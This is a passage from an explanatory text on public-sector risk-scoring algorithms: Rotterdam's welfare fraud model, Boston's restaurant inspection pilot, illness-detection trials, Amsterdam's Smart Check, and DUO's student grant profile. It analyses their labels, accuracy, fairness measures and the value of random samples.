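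Selection could have severe consequences. Some people only had their documents checked, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. An official review later upheld one mother's complaint about such a visit. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that hundreds of people with high scores had lost their benefits since 2018. Recipients had good reason to fear the letter, though the city's account of a routine interview may be accurate for most cases.

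In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee considered how much the purpose of a re-examination should matter, distinguishing those that help people get their paperwork right from those that start from distrust. Low literacy, for example, may well predict mistakes on a form. A city could use it to find people who need help, but a city that investigated them would subject them to a stressful check because of a trait associated with their origin. The committee assumed that practice was closer to strict control and advised against using literacy. The target and the prediction would be the same in both cities, so testing accuracy could not settle whether to use it.

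### Where the labels came from

Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it chose some people to interview at random, some for themed investigations, and the rest from the model's ranking. A themed investigation might cover all the men on welfare in one postcode. When the city rebuilt the model each year, it included the results for all three groups in the training data, including those the model had selected.

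Lighthouse and WIRED also list anonymous tips as a source. The city maintains that tips lead to fraud investigations, a separate procedure in which it uses no algorithm. If findings from tips were among the labels, the model was partly trained on fraud cases and then used to choose people for what the city regards as a routine check. Rotterdam declined to give details of how it had selected the people in the training data.

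About half of the training cases were positive, compared with 21 percent in the random sample. If all groups had been selected the same way, this excess would have raised everyone's scores without changing the order much. But suppose that 21 percent of both men and women have an unlawful benefit, and that investigations prompted by tips find one 60 percent of the time. If the city selected nine-tenths of the men at random and the rest through tips, and did the reverse for women, 25 percent of the men in the training data would be positive and 56 percent of the women. A model trained on these labels would rank women higher only because of how the city had selected them. Lighthouse and WIRED both give a version of this example, but nobody outside the city knows whether anything like it happened.

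The excess is puzzling. The next calculation suggests that only about a third of the cases the model selected may have been unlawful, and 21 percent of randomly selected cases were. No mixture of those two groups could reach 50 percent, so tips or themed investigations must have had a much higher hit rate, or analysts may have left out lawful cases to balance the data, which is a common practice.

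The training data also included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up 6.93 percent of the city's recipients, so a representative set of 12,707 would have included about 880. Even a random sample of 52 could show the group's rate of unlawfulness only to within about 14 percentage points either way, and the model's trees divided those 52 further by sex, language and other traits. The journalists' own tests found that scores fell steadily with age across ten-year steps, a trend that must have come partly from the data on older people. WIRED's conclusion that young people's higher scores rested on a sample too small to be of any use is therefore probably too simple. Still, the model was largely extrapolating when it scored a 22-year-old.

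The city could train the model only on recipients it had re-examined, because people it had never examined had no labels. This rules out the suggestion in Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article for local officials, that the city should have trained the model on all recipients. The city could have trained it on the random sample alone, or weighted the other cases to match the whole population, provided it had recorded how it chose each person.

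### What "50 percent more accurate" means

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than picking people at random, as Lighthouse Reports put it. The natural reading is that the model's hit rate was one and a half times that of random selection:

1.5 × 21% = 31.5%.

Of 1,000 people the city picked by score, about 315 would have had an unlawful benefit and the other 685 would have done nothing wrong. This is an estimate from two published figures, and the city has not released the actual number.

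The estimate could be too high if the city measured the improvement on held-back training cases, half of which were positive. In that sample, a hit rate one and a half times the random rate would be 75 percent, so an unlawful case would be three times as likely as a lawful one to score above the cut-off. Among all recipients, the odds of an unlawful benefit are 21 to 79. Tripling them gives 63 to 79, a hit rate of 44 percent, so 56 percent of those selected would have had a lawful benefit. Under either assumption, most of the people the city selected by score were receiving the right benefit.

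The city also supplied the model's ROC curve, which shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of unlawful cases and what share of lawful cases score above it. Random selection gives a diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve was only slightly better. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the software company Hugging Face, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a fair summary of the whole curve, but it slightly understates how well the model did among the highest scores, the only ones the city used. If the first estimate is right, 1,000 interviews found about 105 more unlawful benefits than random selection would have, and so involved about 105 fewer people whose benefits were correct. The city claims the second advantage in its register entry, which says that the model means fewer invitations for people unlikely to have anything to report. Whether this modest gain was worth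 having depends partly on who the 685 people interviewed despite having correct benefits were.

### Changing one characteristic at a time

Lighthouse used two tests to find out which groups the model put near the top. The first, *statistical parity*, compares the groups as they are. If d = 1 means that a person is in the highest-scoring tenth and G indicates membership of a group, the test asks whether

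P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0).

A difference might come from something else that varies between the groups. Mothers may score higher than other women because they are younger, for example. The second test, *controlled statistical parity*, therefore holds the other characteristics, C, constant:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c).

To test how sex affected the scores, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. Since the copies were otherwise identical, any difference in a person's two scores came from the change of sex. They repeated this for the other inputs. Some inputs had to change together. For example, if one input records that a person has no children, another can't record that they have two. The team found more than 130 such dependencies in the data and code. It also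 ran the tests on an artificial data set with similar statistical patterns, and the results were mostly the same.

| Characteristic | Real people compared | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch-language requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely to be in the top tenth | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Young age | Scores fall as age rises | Average score ranges from 0.45 for the oldest to 0.559 for the youngest |
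| Female sex | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be in the top tenth |
| Parenthood | Slightly more than twice as likely | With one child, 1.09 times the overall rate |

The first column of results is more useful for seeing who faced an investigation, and the second for understanding the model. Parenthood has a large effect in the first column but a small one in the second, so most of the gap came from characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. The pattern is reversed for women because other characteristics partly offset the effect of sex. In the artificial data, men were slightly more likely than women to reach the top tenth before the test isolated sex.

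Language had a larger effect than the single requirement suggests. About 20 inputs concerned a person's Dutch or native language, and changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency together made people 2.22 times as likely to be in the top tenth. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language amounts to indirect discrimination by origin. The link to origin is imperfect, however, since Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented in the top tenth. About half of the people had language code 0, which raised their chance of a high score, and city officials could not explain what the code meant.

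Age was by far the most important input in Rotterdam's own evaluation, nearly three times as important as the next. Its effect on a person's estimated risk is smaller than the scores suggest, because half of the training cases were positive. If that excess were the only distortion, Bayes' rule would convert a score s into a probability among all recipients of

0.21s / [0.21s + 0.79(1 − s)].

The scores of 0.45 and 0.559 would then correspond to probabilities of 18 and 25 percent. Small differences can still decide who gets investigated, because many people have similar scores. WIRED describes a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam who ranks 16,815th from the bottom. Changing his sex moves him up 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent separation after a long relationship and unpaid bills moves him past 27,000th place, into the top tenth. The journalists had to simulate the ranking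 from the average and spread of the city's scores, so these places are approximate.

According to the city's register entry, the model did not process age or health, which is hard to reconcile with the files. El Aazani and colleagues also list age, ADHD and visits to a psychologist among the variables they reviewed in the Rotterdam case. They rejected the two health variables but considered age acceptable in principle, with proper safeguards. Accepting the use of age in principle does not make 52 young people an adequate sample.

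### What the journalists could not test

A group's higher scores may be accurate. If unlawful benefits were twice as common among parents as among other recipients, an accurate model would put more parents near the top of the ranking. If they were equally common, the higher scores would expose lawful parents to more investigations than other lawful recipients without justification. Telling these cases apart requires labels, preferably from the random sample. The city refused Lighthouse's request for the labels, so the model's error rates for women, parents and people with poor Dutch remain unknown outside the city.

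In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) used Lighthouse's artificial data and code to look for ways to make the scores more even across 13 invented profiles. Giving unusual cases different weights reduced the gaps, as did penalising scores that revealed a person's group. Like the earlier work, the thesis lacked verified labels, so Versluis could not test whether the changed scores predicted unlawfulness better or worse.

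Nobody has measured whether the yearly retraining made the model's errors grow. The journalists had one trained model. They compared the inputs of the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions and found 70 percent unchanged, but that does not show how the rankings changed. The city also continued to use random and themed selection, which would have weakened any feedback loop by an unknown amount. Rotterdam could have used its own records to check whether a group's share of the top scores rose from year to year while the rate of irregularities found in that group's random samples stayed the same.

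El Aazani and colleagues recommend that cities keep drawing random samples for this purpose and periodically change the profiles they use. They also advise simpler models, because telling a recipient how many of 500 trees selected her for her age and how many for her housing is not a useful explanation. Their advice is not binding, and the city did not commission it.

### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city had released the files partly to learn from others. The city had changed which inputs the model used four times before it stopped using the model. It came to regard the Dutch-language inputs as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. It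 asked Lighthouse to delete the training data.

Accounts differ on how thoroughly the city had checked the model for bias. The model's code included a test for whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports repeated in a later article on Amsterdam's welfare model that Rotterdam had never run this test. De Rotte agreed, but told WIRED that staff had run similar tests and found over-representation of this kind. Yet in 2021 Richard Moti, a senior city politician, had insisted there was no bias in the model's input or output.

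It is also not entirely clear why the city stopped using the model. The city told Lighthouse that it had suspended the model because of bias it could not remove. WIRED, in a companion article about people under investigation, attributes the pause to outside auditors. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned of biased results in its 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*. The dates given for the suspension range from mid-2021 in Lighthouse's account to February 2022 in the city's register.

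Rotterdam then tried to build a replacement with its own staff. It told the council in June 2023 that it had paused the work. According to the register entry, last changed in July 2024, the city gave up because it could not rule out inputs related to origin. The entry still lists the old model as out of use. The city now has an algorithm advisory board, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2024) mentions an internal evaluation of its oversight of algorithms, which it shared with the council after questions from the national data protection authority. A framework from October 2025 covers any algorithm whose results affect the city, its staff or its residents, with some exceptions (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

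The city has also expanded its fraud investigations conducted without a risk score. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Een pakkans van 100%* (2023), another letter to the council, reports that staff completed 279 of them in 2022 and aimed for 700 in 2023. Most begin with a report from a resident or a city employee. Investigators then consider whether the recipient knew, or should have known, about the mistake, a distinction the model's label left out. But the new findings are selective too, because they depend on whom residents and city employees choose to report.

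## What happened when models were tried in the field

Chicago tested its restaurant model by calculating how it would have reordered past inspections. In a field trial, inspectors check the cases a model has picked and record what they find. Boston ran a field trial on restaurants, and Amsterdam ran one on welfare applications. Researchers also tried sending inspectors to restaurants that web searches or Twitter posts had linked to illness.

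### Boston's tournament

More than 700 people signed up for Boston's contest to predict restaurant violations from Yelp reviews, and 23 of them submitted final algorithms. Glaeser and colleagues, who helped run the contest, scored the algorithms on 364 inspections carried out after the deadline, so none could have been trained on the results. Yelp paid the $5,000 in prizes.

The target was each restaurant's total of violation points, weighted by severity. The scoring rule added a second choice to these weights. If Y is a restaurant's actual total, Ŷ the predicted total and n the number of restaurants, an entry's error was

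√[(1/n) Σ (log(Ŷ + 1) − log(Y + 1))²].

Because a difference between logarithms measures a ratio, the scoring penalized an entrant as much for predicting 1 point for a spotless restaurant as for predicting 41 points for a restaurant with 20. The first error matters little to a city that wants to find its worst kitchens.

Glaeser and colleagues estimated that 364 visits chosen by the winning algorithm would have found 5,406 points, 50 percent more than the 3,604 the city found. They estimated 32 percent more for the runner-up. The algorithms could choose restaurants that the city had not visited in those weeks, so these totals are partly predictions. They are probably too high, because a list of the highest predictions tends to include restaurants whose violations the model has overestimated.

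### Three rankings on one list

The city then tried the runner-up, which its staff expected to be much easier to run than the winner. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives the fullest account but does not name the city. Their earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies it as Boston. Inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40 percent of them, so their choices affected which restaurants got a visit at all.

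The pilot ran from February 1 to March 25, 2016, in four periods of about two weeks, and compared three rankings. For the first, inspectors listed the restaurants in their own ward in the order they planned to visit them. The second ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The third came from the runner-up's random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and was trained on past inspections and Yelp data.

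City staff gave each inspector a shuffled list of the top restaurants from all three rankings and asked them to work down it. The lists held 1,042 restaurants in total, and inspectors visited 361. The main analysis covers restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants listed | Inspected | Share inspected | Average points found |
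|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm had over 70 percent more points than those picked only by inspectors. In the 2019 draft, which used a different sample, the advantage was closer to 50 percent. The random forest beat the simple average by 0.15 points, but the pilot included so few inspections that the true difference could be about four points in either direction. It therefore can't show whether the Yelp data helped. It does show that a city can get a large gain from the simple average, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

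The design avoided a problem that Chicago's test had. Each inspector's list mixed all three rankings, so a strict inspector would have raised the totals for all of them. But the pilot wasn't blind. Managers didn't mention algorithms but told inspectors that the added kitchens came from data and were more likely to have violations. Inspectors had written their own rankings, so they could recognise the additions and may have searched those kitchens harder. To explain the whole gap, this effect would have to be much larger than the gap Jin and Lee found in Florida between new and returning inspectors.

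It is also unclear how well the first ranking reflects the inspectors' ability to predict violations. The city had asked them for the order in which they planned to visit restaurants, and an inspector might put one first because it is next door to another. Glaeser and colleagues treat the ranking as a prediction because the department told inspectors to prioritize likely violators.

### Did the inspectors correct the points or dilute them?

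Inspectors were about half as likely to visit a restaurant that only an algorithm had picked as one that only they had picked, and nearly all of them favoured their own choices. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions, which is slightly too strong. Their averages imply that restaurants on the inspectors' own lists, including those an algorithm had also picked, had about 7.9 points per visit, compared with about 9.2 across all 280 visits. If inspectors had visited only restaurants that an algorithm had listed, the average would have been about 13, assuming the unvisited ones resembled the visited ones. Inspectors achieved roughly a quarter of that possible gain.

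Overriding the list could still have served the public goal, because points are only a proxy for the risk of illness. An inspector who passed over cracked tiles to check a warm fridge would find fewer points but might prevent more illness. If inspectors had been correcting the proxy in this way, severe violations should have made up a larger share of those found at the restaurants they chose, but they did not. In all three groups of restaurants picked by a single method, the lowest-level violations were about four times as common as the highest-level ones.

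Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors were pursuing several other goals. The inspectors' most common explanation was that the list ignored travel distance, yet they often drove past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had picked. The restaurants they chose had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for those chosen by the two algorithms, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. Inspectors also did not favour restaurants with significantly more Yelp reviews, where a fault might affect more diners.

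More likely, inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot reported that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older or cheaper businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors picked were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 years for the random forest's choices and 3.2 for the simple average's. One in ten of the restaurants picked only by inspectors belonged to a chain, while none of the random forest's choices did.

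On the measured goals, then, inspectors' overrides mostly weakened the ranking's effect. Fairness may be an exception. The 2019 draft reports that both algorithms were more likely to prioritise restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and some inspection departments are wary of such targeting. Inspectors may have reduced this targeting by ignoring many of the algorithms' choices, though there is no evidence that they meant to. Nobody checked whether the restaurants inspectors skipped later made people ill.

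Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to its old system, which used no data beyond the number of required inspections and complaints about specific incidents. Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 inspection departments covering 37 American cities. Seven used data-driven algorithms, and every department that had tried a sophisticated one had returned to a simpler method. All 29 left the final choice to inspectors. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors never used them.

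Managers gave reasons for this discretion that a violation count would not reflect. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season begins. Another compared a fast-food restaurant, where food sits out for 15 or 20 minutes, with a small one where it may sit out all day. These are sensible reasons to let inspectors depart from a ranking, but Boston's inspectors could also do this, and their choices show little sign of such knowledge. A department could separate useful corrections from habit by asking inspectors to record why they skipped a listed restaurant.

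### Looking for illness instead of violations

Two other experiments began with signs that diners had fallen ill. *Machine-learned epidemiology* describes FINDER, a system that uses anonymous, aggregated web searches and location data to compute the share of each restaurant's visitors who later searched for terms that suggest food poisoning. Health departments in two cities, one of them Chicago, inspected restaurants where that share was high. Inspectors were 3.1 times as likely to judge these restaurants unsafe as those chosen by existing methods.

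Location histories also helped identify restaurants that people might not think to blame. In 38 percent of cases, the restaurant that had probably caused the illness wasn't the last one the person had visited. People who blame their most recent meal would often report the wrong place, which may be why inspections prompted by complaints are less accurate.

In Las Vegas, health officials tried nEmesis, a system that searches Twitter for signs that people fell ill after eating at a particular venue. *Deploying nEmesis* (Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2016) reports that it was 63 percent more effective than the usual procedure at identifying problem venues. The three-month trial covered the whole metropolitan area and was double-blind, so inspectors did not know which venues the system had flagged and could not look harder at them for that reason. This makes it a cleaner comparison than Boston's.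 Inspectors also found venues without permits, as well as contagious kitchen staff, a hazard that Chicago's inspectors very rarely cited.

These hit rates are not directly comparable with those of routine inspections, mainly because of timing. If a kitchen's fridge fails twice a year, for ten days each time, a routine visit on an arbitrary date has about a 5 percent chance of finding the fault. A visit prompted by ill diners will nearly always find it if the inspector arrives before the repair. The hit rate rises almost twentyfold even though the kitchen is the same. A health department would be right to value the quicker visit, but it shouldn't conclude from this difference that the routine ranking had picked safer restaurants.

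The two kinds of inspection also cover different restaurants. A busy restaurant whose customers carry phones and post online produces plenty of data, while a small café may produce almost none. A method that finds problems only where there is plenty of data can have a high hit rate and still miss most problems. Routine inspections also have to cover the restaurants that produce little data, and they may prevent faults because owners expect a visit.

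Both systems look for illness, but both trials used inspectors' findings to decide whether a selection was correct. If a sick cook infected twenty people on Monday and stayed home on Thursday, an inspector who came on Thursday might find nothing wrong, and the visit would count as a false alarm even though the system had found the right restaurant. An inspector might also find a faulty fridge that had nothing to do with the searches, and that visit would count as a success. The hit rate therefore shows how well illness signals agree with inspectors' findings, which is useful evidence about the old proxy, but it does not measure how much illness was prevented.

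Sadilek and colleagues projected that using nEmesis for every inspection in Las Vegas would prevent more than 9,000 illnesses and 557 hospitalizations a year. These two numbers are hard to reconcile. They also give national figures of 48 million illnesses and 128,000 hospitalizations a year, or one hospitalization for every 375 illnesses. At that rate, preventing 9,000 illnesses would prevent about 24 hospitalizations. The projection may count only illnesses serious enough for someone to report, but either way it is a calculation rather than a result of the trial. To measure the benefit, a department could immediately inspect a randomly chosen half of the flagged restaurants and compare later signs of illness in the two halves.

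### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers normally did this screening and sent suspicious applications to the investigations department, which could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

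Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the public goal of Smart Check as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model's target was whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. Sex, nationality and age were left out. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed to let staff see how each characteristic contributes to a score.

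But explaining the score couldn't make the label objective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Officials might disagree, for example, about whether three recent addresses were worth investigating. If they had been quicker to suspect some groups, the model could reproduce that bias. The label was also an imperfect proxy for the goal, because a case can deserve a closer look without any risk of debt.

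The city dropped age and several other variables after comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project altogether, arguing that checking every applicant by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Changing the model's variables could not resolve that objection. Open Research Amsterdam, a city platform, later described the council's contribution as "valuable input".

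### Four measures of fairness

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four percentages each for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this first model. Those percentages imply approximately the following outcomes per 1,000 people in each group.

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
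|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

These four rows are enough to calculate all four fairness measures. "Wrongly flagged" here means the model flagged an application that officials judged not worth investigating.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
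|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 40% | 33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |

Under the model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on three of the measures but better on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the same proportion of each group would be investigated needlessly.

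Because of that choice, the city could have brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.7 percent and still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants at a higher rate among those with nothing to investigate. The 137 wrongly flagged people would come from only 403 such non-Dutch applicants, compared with 530 Dutch ones, so the chance of a flag would be 34 percent for the non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for the Dutch. An applicant who has done nothing wrong would probably care more about that chance than about the share.

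Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true rates differ, and claims that reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen another. This overstates a correct result, which is that a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot exactly equalize the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate across those groups. If two groups have the same share flagged and the same false discovery rate, then the same share of each group is wrongly flagged. Dividing that share by different proportions of people not worth investigating gives different false positive rates.

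But all four gaps between the groups can narrow at once. Suppose better information allowed the model to flag 270 of the 470 Dutch cases worth investigating, up from 209, while wrongly flagging 140 Dutch applicants, up from 137. The share of Dutch applicants flagged would rise to 41 percent, their false discovery rate would fall to 34 percent, and their false positive rate would rise slightly to 26.4 percent. A city that only adjusts an existing model has less room for such improvements, and Amsterdam's adjustment narrowed one gap while widening another.

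### Reweighting by nationality

Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, so the city reweighted the past cases used in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and less to non-Western ones with that label. It did the reverse for applicants labelled not worth investigating.

Suppose the training data had equal numbers of Western and non-Western applicants, and officials had labelled 50 percent of the Western cases and 60 percent of the non-Western ones worth investigating. Weights of 1.1 for the Western cases labelled worth investigating and 0.9 for the other Western cases would raise the Western rate to 55 percent. Weights of about 0.92 and 1.13 for the corresponding non-Western cases would lower the non-Western rate to 55 percent. A model trained on these weighted cases is less likely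 to raise the score for a characteristic merely because it is common among non-Western applicants.

Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on where the original difference came from. The weights offset a bias in the labels if officials had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, but they hide a real difference if those applications did contain more errors, perhaps because the forms were harder for newcomers. The labels alone can't show which explanation is right.

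On the earlier applications, the method made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as intended. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women.

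### The pilot of 2023

The reweighted model then screened nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. An official checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged.

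The city's tests had suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the flagged applications were hardly more likely to be worth investigating. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so there were no caseworker results from the same period. The check on flagged applications may explain why these accounts differ, in which case the model was compared with caseworkers' earlier results for other applicants.

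One likely reason for the extra flags is that the training data contained far more positive cases than the real applications did. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent in practice. Assuming exactly half and 7 percent, the correction used earlier for Rotterdam's scores turns the threshold of 0.56 into a probability of

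(0.07 × 0.56) / (0.07 × 0.56 + 0.93 × 0.44) = 0.087,

or about 9 percent. An applicant whose score only just earned a flag would therefore have had roughly a 91 percent chance of not being worth investigating. People with higher scores would have had a higher probability, so 9 percent isn't the hit rate for everyone flagged. For a score to mean an even chance, it would have had to be 0.93.

The calculation assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, and that positive and negative cases in real life resembled those in training except in their proportions. It also assumes that the 7 percent of people caseworkers flagged was the share truly worth investigating, although caseworkers flagged some people needlessly and must have missed others. If the true share was 3.5 percent, a score of 0.56 means about 4 percent, and if it was 20 percent, the score means about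 24 percent. Even 24 percent would be a low threshold for a system meant to reduce investigations.

Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags. The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. The first model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. In the pilot, wrong flags were more likely for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, and 22 percent more likely for women than for men.

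Something other than excessive reweighting must explain the difference between the tests. The same reweighted model had looked nearly even by nationality on the earlier applications, and the bias by sex also reversed, though the city had not tried to correct for sex. The applicants may have changed, or the officials checking the flags may have judged them differently, which is a real possibility because the label is so subjective.

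Chance could also have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men and 36.6 percent of the women, the relative gap would still be 22 percent, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. A longer pilot would have helped, and Paul de Koning, who managed this one, wanted about 12 more months.

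In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later explained that enormous bias in an algorithm would have been very hard to justify. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the decision in autumn 2024, but both fuller accounts give 2023.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

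Stopping was reasonable given the evidence, because the model hadn't reduced investigations and the city couldn't rule out that it was discriminating. But stopping also restored the old procedure, in which the city had found in its own analysis that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Nobody had tried to correct that systematically. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested a different target, people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

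## What randomly chosen inspections reveal

The pilots in Boston and Amsterdam produced results only for cases that a person or a model had picked. A random sample also includes cases that nobody had a reason to pick, so it shows both the base rate of violations and how many occur in cases the model didn't select. If inspectors also record information other than the target on these visits, the sample can also help show whether the target was the right one.

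Suppose the invented town had sent inspectors to 100 randomly chosen restaurants and asked them to note warm fridges separately. On average, they would have found 20 violations, 8 of them in the newer buildings that the model never selects. They would also have found 5 warm fridges, 4 of them in newer buildings. The town would have learned that its model missed 40 percent of violations but 80 percent of the faults that make people ill.

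Cities seldom keep random samples. Rotterdam, whose sample showed a 21 percent rate of unlawful benefits, was an exception. The strongest studies come from national agencies, which have far more cases and sometimes a legal duty to measure error. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, note that the law requires many American federal agencies to estimate their improper payments as well as pursue them.

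### Home visits to Dutch students

Some Dutch students receive a grant for living away from their parents, and the agency that pays it, DUO, sends investigators to check their addresses. From 2012 to June 2023 it ranked recipients with a risk profile, a fixed formula that involved no machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the range of scores as 0 to 180. The formula itself appears in Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a non-profit foundation:

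score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students in the most basic vocational courses. R₂ depended on the student's age and distance from their parents, and R₃ depended on how long the student had lived away and on mismatches between recorded ages. Officials had chosen the criteria from experience and common sense. In 2010 they set the weights using data on 934 students, but kept no record of how they had picked those students.

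Algorithm Audit tested this formula on random samples that DUO had drawn in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much misuse there was in total. It could not use the results of the home visits for this, because the formula had helped to choose whom to visit.

| Random sample | Misuse overall | In the two highest risk classes | In all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14 of 387 (3.6%) | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 7 of 338 (2.1%) |
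| 2017 | 11 of 293 (3.8%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

The 2014 sample partly supports the profile. Misuse was about seven times as common in the two highest classes as in the rest, but those classes contained only half of the misuse. The other half, scaled up to all 268,030 recipients, comes to about 4,800 students whom the profile had ranked lower. This estimate is very rough because it is based on seven cases.

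By 2017 the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education, so that year's sample contained only vocational students. DUO had considered adjusting the profile but left it unchanged. In this sample, the students the profile ranked as highest risk misused the grant less often than the others, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The profile also treated younger students as riskier, but misuse was more common among students over 20 in 2014 and among younger students in 2017.

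The random samples also help explain DUO's high hit rate. Its targeted checks found misuse in 38.9 percent of cases in 2014, nearly eleven times the rate in the random sample. But DUO's staff chose whom to check by going through the ranked list by hand. They removed couples and residents of student houses, and looked for odd arrangements, such as a student registered with a family with small children or at an address that wasn't a home. Judging by the random sample, selecting students by risk score alone would have given a hit rate of about 14 percent. Staff selection probably accounts for the rest, unless the targeted checks were also more thorough. In 2019, when the profile may no longer have worked at all, targeted checks still found misuse in 35.3 percent of cases.

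Still, not every rule the staff followed was a good one. They had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, a criterion the profile had already counted. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Among students living within two kilometres of their parents, the random samples found misuse by 5 of 40 in 2014 and none of 52 in 2017. Living nearby therefore can't by itself explain a hit rate of 35 percent. National statistics later made it possible to compare students by origin, and Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their scores were low.

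Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples did not justify using age or type of education. The Dutch government (2024) accepted this for education, calling it an insufficiently relevant criterion. But the samples were too small to rule out a link between these criteria and misuse. DUO would have needed about 750 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3 and 6 percent, and its larger sample had 387 in total. The conclusion rests on missing evidence, but it is fair, because an agency that uses a criterion to decide whose home to enter should have to show that the criterion works.

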